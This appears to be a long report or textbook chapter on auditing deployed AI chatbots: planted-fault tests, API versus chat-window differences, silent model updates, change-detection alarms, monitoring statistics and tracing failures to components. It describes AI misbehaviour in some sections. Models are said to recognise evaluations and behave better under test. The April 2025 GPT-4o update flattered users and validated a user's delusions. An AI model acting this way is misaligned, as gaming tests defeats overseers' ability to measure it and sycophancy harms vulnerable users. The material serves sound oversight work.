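A clean audit may mean that the system is sound or that the auditor is bad at finding faults. To tell which, someone has to hide known faults in a system and see whether the auditor finds them. A blinded test from November 2026 did this by hiding faults in medical prediction models and using a language model as the auditor.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used public records of stroke patients to train eight models that predict death or dependency from 25 facts about a patient. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in every copy. Some copies understated the risk for a particular group of patients, lowering a 50% risk to about 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that greater age, for instance, lowered the predicted risk. The rest had a sudden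 jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary value, such as a particular blood pressure. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, examined each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and get predictions from the models, but it could not see inside them and was not told about the planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first run.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. Its three runs on each model always gave the same result, so by the clustering formula the 72 runs count as only 24 independent runs, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. All three misses were on one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

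A program could check 1,089 of the problems the auditor reported, and 655 of them (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described real features of the models that were too small to meet the threshold. Another 79 held only for some patients, and 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, did not show up in the models at all. Liu and Yang broke the failures down this way after seeing the results, so the breakdown deserves less weight than the 60%.

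A reader who doesn't know whether a model has a serious flaw can't trust the first item on the list of problems without checking it. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed problems, and in 11 of those 21 the first problem listed did not show up in the model.

A simple script found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favours the script because its developers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, gave it the list of known risk factors, and built it around the same measures as the check. The language model had to supply the medical knowledge itself. But its instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show how well the model would find a kind it hadn't been told about. For faults that an operator can already describe, such as a deadline that differs from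 the policy page, a script is probably the better choice.

Access to the models' internals seems to matter little for this kind of work. In an earlier study of simulated networks, Liu and Yang (*Computation, not weight access*, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did as well with predictions alone as with the networks' weights, as long as it could run calculations.

None of this gives a detection rate for chatbots. A stroke model takes 25 numbers and returns one, so an auditor can change a patient's age, hold everything else fixed and see exactly how the output changes, for thousands of invented patients in a single calculation. A chatbot accepts any text and may answer the same question differently the next time, and a person or an imperfect judge has to score its replies. The planted flaws were also large, and most of them affected many of the patients. A chatbot's fault may appear only in a narrow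 case, such as when a customer writes in Malay about a cancelled connecting flight.

The design would transfer better than the result. An operator could make a test copy of its chatbot, change one refund deadline, delete a page from the document store and remove an instruction to refuse legal questions, without telling the auditor. The share of these planted faults that the auditor found would be direct but rough evidence about the method. An auditor who usually misses a quarter of such faults could still find all ten in a test, and faults that nobody thought to plant may be harder to find.

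## Does the result hold in live use and after updates?

An audit's result may not hold for the service that customers use a month later, even if the auditor scored every answer correctly and caught every planted fault. The test may have reached the chatbot by a different route from customers' messages, or someone may have updated the model since. The model may also behave better when a conversation looks like a test, in which case the result never applied to the live service.

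### The API and the chat window

Large tests usually go through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model and collect the replies. Customers type into a chat window, which can add its own instructions, filters and rules for switching between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ChatGPT's behaviour differs between the two.

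The study used 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark. In most, the user showed signs of mania or was drawn to conspiracy theories. In one, the user believes that the lifts in their building stop at whatever floor they think of. Another language model, Kimi K2, played this trusting user for 20 turns. Each opening was used with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the chat window, which made 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Research assistants pasted the messages into the chat window by hand.

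Two assistants graded every reply, and so did GPT-5. They looked for four bad behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four good ones (pushback, de-escalation, changing the subject to something safer and referring the user to help). Each instance got a strength from 1 to 3. The score is the total strength per reply, averaged over the 14 conversations. These are the human graders' scores, with standard errors in brackets:

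| Model and route | All bad behaviours | All good behaviours | Sycophancy | Referring to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 1.66 (0.25) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 0.77 (0.26) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| ChatGPT-5, chat | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.85 (0.27) |

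ChatGPT-4o scored much worse through the API than in the chat window. ChatGPT-5 scored slightly better through the API, but the standard errors are large enough that the difference could be due to chance. The gap also varies by behaviour, since sycophancy scores barely differed between the API and the chat window for either model. An auditor therefore can't test through the API and apply a standard correction.

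The study can't show which layer of the chat product caused the gap. Kirgis and colleagues assumed that both routes used the same underlying models, because OpenAI's documentation implies it. The graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across single behaviours, and 0.21 for sycophancy). The user was simulated, the chats ran without memory of earlier sessions, and both models are now old. I would not use these figures to predict the gap for another chatbot, but they are a good reason to measure it.

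An operator can check fairly cheaply whether the result holds in live use. The auditor runs most of the questions by API, then enters 100 of them in the customers' chat window and compares the failure rates. If the rates differ clearly, the report should give the chat window's rate as the main result, with its wider margin of error.

### One endpoint, two months apart

SpiralBench's developer tested the ChatGPT-5 endpoint (the address at which an API offers a particular model) in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues tested it again in early October with the same 14 openings. The model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's API scores stayed roughly the same between the two dates, which makes it less likely that the change came from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

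Only GPT-5 graded this comparison. The human graders also found more good behaviour than bad in the October conversations, but the ratio was about 2.6 to 1. The endpoint's name ended in "latest", and according to OpenAI's documentation it points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. An operator who builds on such an endpoint accepts that the model can change.

The August result was useful for as long as the August version was in service, and comparing it with the October result showed that the behaviour had changed. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that all the attention to testing models for safety is "practically for naught" because the deployed model can differ the next day.

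### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of an update that passed its tests but failed in use. Before releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI ran automated tests, had expert testers talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automated test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some experts thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

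The new version of ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the reports. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred in turn to the old version, the new version, the new version with amended instructions, and the old version again. Accurate results from a test of ChatGPT on the Wednesday before the release would have been out of date by Friday.

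OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users also relied partly on those ratings, so it was a poor check on this change, because a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial.

A sycophancy test would have helped only if it covered flattery and validation, which made up much of what users complained about. The expert testers' judgments were closer to the truth than the automated test results, although the testers had no scores to support them. An auditor should therefore leave time for open-ended conversation with the system and report anything that seemed odd, even if it wasn't measured.

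OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, let behavioural problems block a release, and announce even subtle updates. In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published few technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

### What can change, and how often it does

The developer, or another company that hosts the model, can change these things without telling the operator:

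- the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training)
- hidden instructions and safety filters
- settings that control how it picks its words
- the software and hardware it runs on
- the rules that send some requests to a different model.

The operator controls its own instructions, filters, documents, search settings, tools and interface, but the person who commissioned the audit may not hear about every change to them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. xAI blamed one on a bad update and two on rogue employees.

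Many operators choose a dated version of a model hoping it will stay the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether this held for six OpenAI model names, four of them dated. OpenAI's older API returned each reply with a "system fingerprint", a code for the set-up that produced the reply. Over two months in 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each name. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no single fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a model's replies.

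These fingerprints are weak evidence of changes in behaviour. OpenAI has not published exactly what they mean, and a new one might only reflect a different group of servers. Chauvin and colleagues instead checked the outputs of 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months in 2025, and found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a dated version of GPT-4o for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints. The studies cover different months, so they don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that much of the fingerprint variation makes little difference to what users read.

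Other providers' models changed more often. Across all providers, endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year. If changes arrived at random at that rate, about 19% of endpoints would change within three months and 58% within a year. Averages ranged from zero for some providers to 2.2 a year for Fireworks. Of the 37 changes, 34 were to models whose weights are public. Nobody knows how much these changes affected the answers. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about the changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

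A host can also swap in a different model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single reply would reveal this, so a short audit can easily miss the change.

### When the model recognises a test

Even if nothing changes, a model may treat an auditor differently from a customer. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mention that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. This raises the suspicion that those models behave differently in ordinary use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for measuring shifts in a model's behaviour after release, but acknowledges that it can't detect a shift that a model hides because it recognises the test.

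Suppose a chatbot recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and makes no mistakes in them, but fails in 2% of all other conversations, including those with customers. In 1,000 test conversations, the auditor should expect about four failures, a rate of 0.4%. The usual 95% interval would run from about 0.1% to 1.0%, but the true rate for customers would be 2%. More tests of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 0.4%.

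A clean result therefore does not show that the system behaves equally well when nobody is testing it. The upper limit from the rule of three applies only to conversations that the system treats like the test conversations. A failure counts whether or not the model recognised the test.

It is unclear how much it matters if an ordinary customer-service chatbot can recognise a test. There is no obvious reason why a model would give the right refund deadline in a test and a wrong one to customers, and most such errors probably come from documents or search. I worry more about tests of misconduct, such as whether an agent with access to payments stays within its authority. Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by using real customers' wording, ordinary accounts and a normal pace of messages, but they can't prove that these measures worked.

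A test can also miss a fault because of the model's reasoning setting. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that a few hundred words of reasoning hid most of the drift it measured. A model may pass a safety test with reasoning on and fail it with reasoning off, and companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. The auditor should use the setting that customers get, and the operator should treat a change to that setting as a change to the system.

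### Sampling real conversations

The most direct check on a test result is to review a random sample of the system's answers to real users. If the chatbot failed 1% of the auditor's questions but 4% of the logged ones, the test did not represent live use. The cause could be the access route, the mix of questions, a later update or the system detecting that it was being tested, and the comparison alone won't show which.

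These logs contain things people told a chatbot believing that no auditor would read them. The operator should remove names, addresses and account numbers before the auditor sees anything, let reviewers read the sample only on the operator's computers, and set a date for deleting it. The operator should also state in its privacy notice that someone may review users' conversations. Data-protection law may set stricter conditions.

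Redaction can also remove details that reviewers need. If someone deletes every date from a conversation about a late refund claim, a reviewer can no longer tell whether the chatbot answered correctly. Replacing details consistently, for example by moving all dates in a conversation by the same number of days, preserves more of this information, though it can change how a rule tied to a calendar date applies. A person has to work out the correct answer for each conversation, so log review takes far more effort per question than a test with a prepared answer key.

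The sample should be random. Complaints are useful for finding faults but not for estimating a failure rate, because many customers never find out that an answer was wrong.

### Version records and cheap alarms

Along with the auditor's dated copies, the operator can store a hash (a short code calculated from a file) for each part of the system it controls. If anyone alters a word of the instructions or the refund policy, the new hash won't match the stored one. This costs almost nothing and covers the parts of the system that the operator changes most often.

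The hosted model is harder to identify, because the operator has only its name. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger option, running the model inside protected hardware that signs every reply together with a record of the exact configuration. That would establish which model is running, but it needs the provider's cooperation and equipment that doesn't yet exist for commercial AI services at scale. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, proposes digitally signed reports on the application itself. An operator can produce these without the model's provider, but they don't identify the hosted model.

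What an operator can often do is watch for signs that the model has changed. The method used by Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, that is, the logarithms of the chances the model gave them. These vary a little from one request to the next, so the method compares averages from two periods:

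S = (1/n) × sum over all n tokens of |average log probability before − average log probability after|

A program checks whether S is too large to be due to chance by shuffling the replies between the two periods many times and counting how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as one additional training step. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that examine the text of replies.

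The alarm doesn't show what changed or whether customers will notice. It also works only where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. *API-TAIL* needs only the returned text. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints, so an operator who ran it weekly might get three or four false alarms a year. It detected a swap affecting 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

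After an alarm, the operator needs to find out whether the answers have got worse, and the simplest way is to ask the system a fixed set of questions. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running such a set continuously. It gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, the assistant sometimes fails to do so, and software that checks only for errors and slow replies does not detect the change.

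Comparing the answers question by question lets an auditor detect smaller changes with a small set of questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 190 of 200 questions right one week and 181 the next. If the auditor treats the two weeks as separate samples, the drop from 95% to 90.5% could be chance. But suppose 12 answers went from right to wrong and only 3 went from wrong to right. If the chatbot had not changed, each switch would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the result justifies a closer look.

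The operator should also keep separate scores for separate behaviours. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a single overall score would have missed the change because only some of the measured traits were affected. An operator that wants to change both the model and its instructions should test each change separately before testing them together. *AI Assurance* ranks making both changes at once as the riskiest kind of update. If the answers get worse after such an update, the operator won't know which change to undo.

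### Continuous monitoring as a statistical problem

Someone who checks a chatbot every week will eventually get a bad result by chance. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. Cutting the weekly chance to about 0.1% lowers the yearly chance to about 5%, but a real fault then takes longer to trigger the alarm.

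In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that auditors should treat all monitoring as estimating the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. For Alder Row, the limit might be wrong deadlines in no more than 2% of answers. Reviewers would score a random sample each week, and the operator would step in once the evidence of a higher rate was strong enough. They suggest building on existing statistical methods that remain valid however often someone looks at the data, but theirs is a position paper and includes no experiments.

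More data won't settle what the limit should be. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found the tool biased against Black defendants and its developer found it fair, but they used different definitions of fairness. An operator could monitor a chatbot for years and still face a similar dispute over whether a refusal counts as a failure.

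Human review is the main running cost, and *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reduce it. The method either accepts each AI decision or sends it to an expert, who can correct it. It aims to use as few reviews as possible while keeping the fraction of AI errors that go unreviewed below a limit the user sets. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the stream of decisions. The paper tests the method on screening harmful requests and labelling data, where a decision can wait for an expert. A customer in a live chat may not wait, so a chatbot's operator would probably have to correct some answers after the customer had read them.

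There is no agreed schedule for monitoring deployed AI systems. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, list how often to monitor as an open question.

### Expiry dates and changes that void a finding

A finding should expire on a fixed date or when the system changes in a way that could affect it, whichever comes first. The fixed date covers changes that nobody notices. Given the rates above, three months is a reasonable default for a hosted model, and it matches the quarterly retests of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. A chatbot that advises on medicines may need a shorter period, while a system that runs on the operator's own computers with a frozen document store could have a longer one.

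Here is a sample list for Alder Row, the invented housing association from the scope statement. Its auditor finished testing repair deadlines in English and Polish on 13 November 2026.

| Change | What it voids | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces or retires the model version | All findings | Repeat the full test |
| A change alarm goes off, but the version name is the same | Nothing yet | Run the fixed questions within a week, and repeat the full test if the answers are worse |
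| Alder Row edits the instructions or shortens the model's reasoning | All findings | Repeat the full test |
| Alder Row or the developer changes a filter | All findings | Run the fixed questions first, then retest a fresh sample in both languages |
| A new repairs policy takes effect | All findings on deadlines | Write a new answer key, then repeat the full test |
| Alder Row changes the search settings or adds many documents | All findings | Check that the right passages still reach the model, then retest a sample |
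| The chatbot gains a tool for booking repairs | All findings until the fixed questions show no decline | Test bookings separately |
| Alder Row adds Romanian | Nothing in English or Polish, if nothing else changes | Test Romanian before making any claim about it |
| The chat window gets a new colour scheme | Nothing | Record the date |
| 13 February 2027 passes | All findings | Repeat the full test on new questions |

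A strict list can discourage repairs. Alder Row's chatbot did badly in Polish, and the obvious repair is to change its instructions, which would also void the good result in English. An operator that had just paid for that result might put off the repair. The contract should therefore include the price of one retest after repairs.

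## What does one operator's audit show about other deployments?

Alder Row's chatbot gave the wrong repair deadline, or none, for 4% of the auditor's Polish questions. This doesn't show that a second housing association's chatbot has the same problem, even if it runs on the same model. The model may not have caused Alder Row's failures, or something in the second association's system may prevent them. Nor does the result show that AI chatbots in general are bad at Polish, since other companies' models may not share the fault.

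### Did the model cause the failure?

*Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by Resaro and Partnership on AI, describes an assistant that answers lawyers' questions from national case law and legislation. Resaro, a testing firm, found that the assistant scored high on groundedness, but its search often missed the most relevant texts in the assistant's store, so a lawyer could get an accurate summary of the wrong cases. This fault had little to do with the model, so another operator with the same model and a better search would probably not have it.

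Some faults come from a combination of components. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a crisis response, and the company receives a formal report on an employee who had a stressful day. Tests of the model alone would miss this fault. Tests of the whole application might catch it, but often couldn't show which combination of components caused it. The paper is a conceptual argument with no measurements, so it doesn't show how common such faults are.

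Auditors can seldom identify the cause of a behaviour from outputs alone, as Verify AI found when the insurer's chatbot refused fair questions. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal reason, using a graph of the supply chain in which a function produces each component from the ones before it. If two different sets of functions lead to the same final behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which set produced it. The graph covers only models and datasets, but the same reasoning applies to filters and instructions.

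### Changing one component at a time

An auditor with a test copy of the system can rerun the failed questions with one part changed.

| What the auditor does | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| Reruns the system unchanged | If some failures stop, they are intermittent, and every later step needs repeats |
| Gives the model the correct passage by hand | If the failures stop, the search or the document store caused them |
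| Switches off the filters | If the failures stop, a filter was blocking or altering good answers |
| Replaces the operator's instructions with one plain line | If the failures stop, the instructions contributed |
| Swaps in another model | If the failures stop, the first model contributed |
| Sends the question and the correct passage to the bare model | If the failures continue, the model can fail without the rest of the system |

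Suppose five of Alder Row's six Polish failures stop when the auditor supplies the correct passage, but the sixth persists even on the bare model, which misreads *dni robocze* (working days) as calendar days. The five failures come from Alder Row's search, so they aren't evidence about anyone else's chatbot. The sixth is worth reporting to any landlord who uses that model in Polish.

Rerunning the six questions on the unchanged chatbot matters because the auditor picked them for the chatbot's failures. If the chatbot fails each one half the time, it will pass about three on a second attempt without any repair. The auditor should also rerun some questions that the chatbot passed the first time, because a change can make the chatbot fail them.

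Single changes can mislead when two components act together. Say the instructions tell a chatbot to answer in one sentence, and the policy page leaves an important exception to its second paragraph. The failure rates might look like this:

| | One-sentence rule kept | One-sentence rule removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original page | 12% | 2% |
| Exception moved to the first line | 2% | 1% |

Either change alone removes 10 points, so an auditor who tried only one would call it the cause. Together they remove 11 points rather than 20. If instead two filters both block a fair question, switching off either one changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. Five components that can each be switched on or off give 32 combinations, so the auditor usually has to choose which ones to test.

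A detailed log may not be enough to identify which step caused a failure. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) corrupted the first, second or third search in a system that searches several times before answering. They let the system carry on, then tested whether automatic methods could identify the corrupted search. For faults in the second or third search, an LLM judge that read the log and a method that repaired one search at a time were right in only 25–48% of failures. Guessing among three searches would be right about a third of the time. A third method found 91% of the faults in the first search, but only because it blamed that search in 96% of all failures. The samples were small, at 21 to 43 failures for each position, and the methods had access to the correct answer, which an auditor may not have.

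In another test, Pothuru and colleagues changed a single fact in an otherwise relevant document. When the fault was in the second search, repairing one search and holding the others fixed identified it in 59% of 51 failures. Repairing a search and letting the system redo everything after it identified the fault in only 14%. This method probably did worse because it tried the first search first, and redoing everything after that also replaced the corrupted second search. The answer was then correct, so the method attributed the failure to the first search. An auditor who changes one component should therefore hold later steps fixed where possible.

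Logs from systems where several AI agents share the work are at least as hard to read. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models could find the decisive mistake in failure logs from 127 such systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time but found the decisive step in only 14.2% of cases, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). *DoVer* (2025) raised GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the decisive step from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the human annotators' rules.

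Those rules affect which component is blamed for a failure. If one component invents a fact and a later checker should have caught it, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes the failure to the checker. This convention makes sense for someone repairing the system, but it is a poor guide for other operators, who may use the same model with a different checker. The auditor should therefore report both the invented fact and the missed check.

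### Who else may have the fault

A failure that an auditor reproduces on the bare model gives other operators of that model version a reason to test for it, though their own filters or instructions may prevent it from reaching customers. ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat window, which shows how much the surrounding product can matter. A good result is even harder to generalise, because one operator's filter may hide a weakness in the model that appears in another operator's deployment.

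Failures of search, instructions and filters rarely carry over to other deployments unless the operators share a component or supplier. Operators sometimes buy the same filter, copy the same template of instructions or hire the same vendor to build their search, and they may not know it. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a company usually knows its direct suppliers but may not know about connections further up the chain. For example, two airlines with chatbots from rival vendors could depend on the same moderation service, and a bad update to it would affect both. Hopkins and colleagues also describe upstream changes that no downstream adjustment can undo. A fault of that kind may affect each client until the supplier fixes it or the client changes supplier.

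The newspaper's conclusion about chatbots in general holds only if different developers' models share the fault. There is some evidence that models share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, two models that erred independently would choose the same one a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

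*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no forecasting questions. This result is weaker than it sounds because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any belief about the world.

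Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) rightly warns that counting providers can overstate how different their models are. So if a failure continues in the swap test after the auditor switches to another company's model, the first model could still be at fault, because both may have the same fault.

### The spread between operators

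How much error rates differ between operators is something an auditor with one client can't measure. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true error rates across operators. If an auditor picks an operator at random and asks it *n* independent questions, the variance of the result around the average for all operators is roughly

τ² + p(1 − p)/n

where p is the typical error rate. More questions shrink the second term and leave the first alone. Verify AI sent about 160,000 queries to one insurer's chatbot, and they contain no information about τ. The usual formula for a standard deviation divides by the number of sites minus one, which for a single site is zero.

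Now take five operators whose chatbots have error rates of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11%, and ignore any measurement error. The mean is 6% and the standard deviation is 3.9 percentage points. A rough 95% prediction interval for a sixth operator is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k) = 6 ± 2.78 × 3.87 × 1.10 = 6 ± 11.8

where s is the standard deviation, k is the number of sites, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. An error rate can't be negative, so the interval runs from 0 to about 18%. The 95% interval for the average of all operators is narrower, at about 1% to 11%, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the range for the next operator.

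Even the 18% upper end depends on error rates following a bell curve. If the logarithms of the rates follow one instead, which is plausible for small percentages, the same five results give an interval from 0.6% to 44%. Five sites are too few to tell which assumption is better. With twenty operators and the same mean and spread, the 18% would fall to about 14%. Adding more operators would hardly lower it further, because error rates really do differ between operators.

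A regulator with 5,000 questions who wants an industry's average should spread them across operators. With this amount of variation, asking 500 questions at each of ten operators gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with 3.9 points for asking all 5,000 at one operator.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treat a similar problem for questions. As Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains, they distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across a wider population of similar ones. They use mixed models, a type of regression that can split the variation in results by source. An analyst with audits of many operators could add the operator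 as another source:

log-odds of a right answer = overall level + operator's effect + question's effect

This works only if several operators face some of the same questions. Otherwise the analyst can't tell a bad chatbot from a hard test.

### What a single case can still do

One wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot was enough to prove that a company's chatbot can contradict a page it links to. A single case can also refute a universal claim. If a developer says that its model never invents a citation when given the source, one logged counterexample disproves the claim, provided the auditor used the version and settings the claim covers.

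A case is most useful to other operators when it suggests how a failure happened. Alder Row's search split a table of deadlines in two, and the model received only the half with the emergency repairs. Another landlord can check for the same problem in an afternoon, or rule it out without running any queries if its documents contain no tables. The chatbot's 4% failure rate alone would be of little use to that landlord.

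A case can also improve the next audit. After the legal research result, an auditor has good reason to score search separately from writing, even for a client in a different industry. The extra test takes little work, so it is worth running even if the fault is rare. Only a series of audits can show how often it finds anything.

### Which audits get published

Pooling published audits gives a larger sample, but not a random one, because operators decide whether to commission an audit and some also decide whether anyone else may read it.

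For example, if 60 of 100 operators have an error rate of 2% and the other 40 have a rate of 10%, the average is 5.2%. If half of the operators with the lower rate publish an audit but only a tenth of the others do, readers see 30 audits reporting 2% and 4 reporting 10%, an average of 2.9%. With ten times as many operators publishing at the same rates, there would be more reports, but their average would still be 2.9%.

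Selection can also make systems look worse than they are. An operator may hire an auditor because customers have complained, and a testing firm may prefer to write about audits where its method found problems. Resaro's case studies illustrate its own framework, so they probably feature results that make it look useful. The Singapore case studies cannot replace a random sample either, because their operators volunteered and their scores are confidential.

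No study appears to have measured how strongly selection affects published AI audits. A testing programme could make this easier to judge by reporting how many audits it began and how many led to a public result, without identifying anyone. In the example, suppose readers know that 100 audits took place, and that 30 of the 34 published ones met a 5% limit. The other 66 could all have passed or all have failed, so between 30% and 96% of the 100 met the limit. Readers who didn't know the total would probably assume 88%, the share among published audits.

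### A shared core of tests

Even audits chosen at random would be hard to compare if each auditor wrote different questions and counted refusals differently. The most practical remedy is for every audit to include the same small set of tests, in addition to those written for the particular deployment.

The common set can contain the same procedures but not the same facts, because an airline's chatbot has no information about repairs. For example, each auditor could draw 100 questions from the operator's documents by the same rule, object to each right answer in the same words, and ask 50 questions that the documents don't settle. They would also use the same definition of a refusal and check the LLM judge in the same way. Comparisons would still be rough, since fare rules are harder to explain than a two-page repairs policy.

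A deployment still needs its own tests. For example, AI Verify Foundation lists a Sandbox engagement in which Vulcan tested an internal chatbot at the Thai company Kasikorn Business Technology Group in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A common set of tests would be unlikely to include all four.

On 14 October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched a performance test for finished applications, including the operator's own data, prompts, search and guardrails, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Because the test covers these parts, it is the right one for the client, but much of the result will apply only to that client. In August, NIST (2026) published TEVV-Athlon, a framework that gives evaluators a common structure and lets them adapt the tests to each application.

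NIST also started a programme in July that tests AI models with common data, metrics and scoring, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme hides the test data from developers so that they can't train on it, but it doesn't test operators' systems. Hiding a common set of questions would be harder in an operator's audit, because the questions end up in the operator's logs as soon as the auditor asks them. The organisers would have to replace the questions regularly.

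### Grades from A to E

Resaro's AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI) reports a system's quality on separate indicators, typically about fifteen, each graded from A (state of the art) to E (inadequate). The indicators are worded for managers as well as engineers, and each is backed by automated tests. ASQI gives no overall score because a good result for accuracy could hide a bad one for security.

Resaro and Partnership on AI describe its use by the interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg, a German state. The ministry wanted a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about crime statistics, and planned to launch it a few weeks before an election. Resaro graded the chatbot on twelve indicators, including accuracy, robustness to misspellings, and resistance to malicious instructions. The minister received the grades, and staff could look up individual prompts to see the chatbot's limits. Resaro says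 the chatbot has since performed as expected, but gives no figures.

Grades are easier to compare than pages of metrics, but they lose information. Suppose B means an error rate of 2–5% and C means 5–10%. Alder Row's Polish result of 4% earns a B, but its margin of error, from 1.8% to 8.5%, covers most of the C range. The report should print the rate and margin of error next to the letter. It should also give the date, because the state of the art changes. Resaro wants the indicators to be independent of each other, which is hard to achieve. In the legal assistant, for instance, a poor search would also lower the score for correct answers.

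ASQI is not yet a standard, but Resaro and Partnership on AI wrote in their May 2026 report that it was "being prepared for standardisation" at ETSI, a European standards body. Resaro describes its chatbot index as a beta version. It also offers free software with which operators can run indices of their own design, so a B on one operator's index may not mean the same as a B on another's. OECD's *Resaro AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI tools, carries a notice that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the tools it lists.

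### ISO/IEC 42119-8

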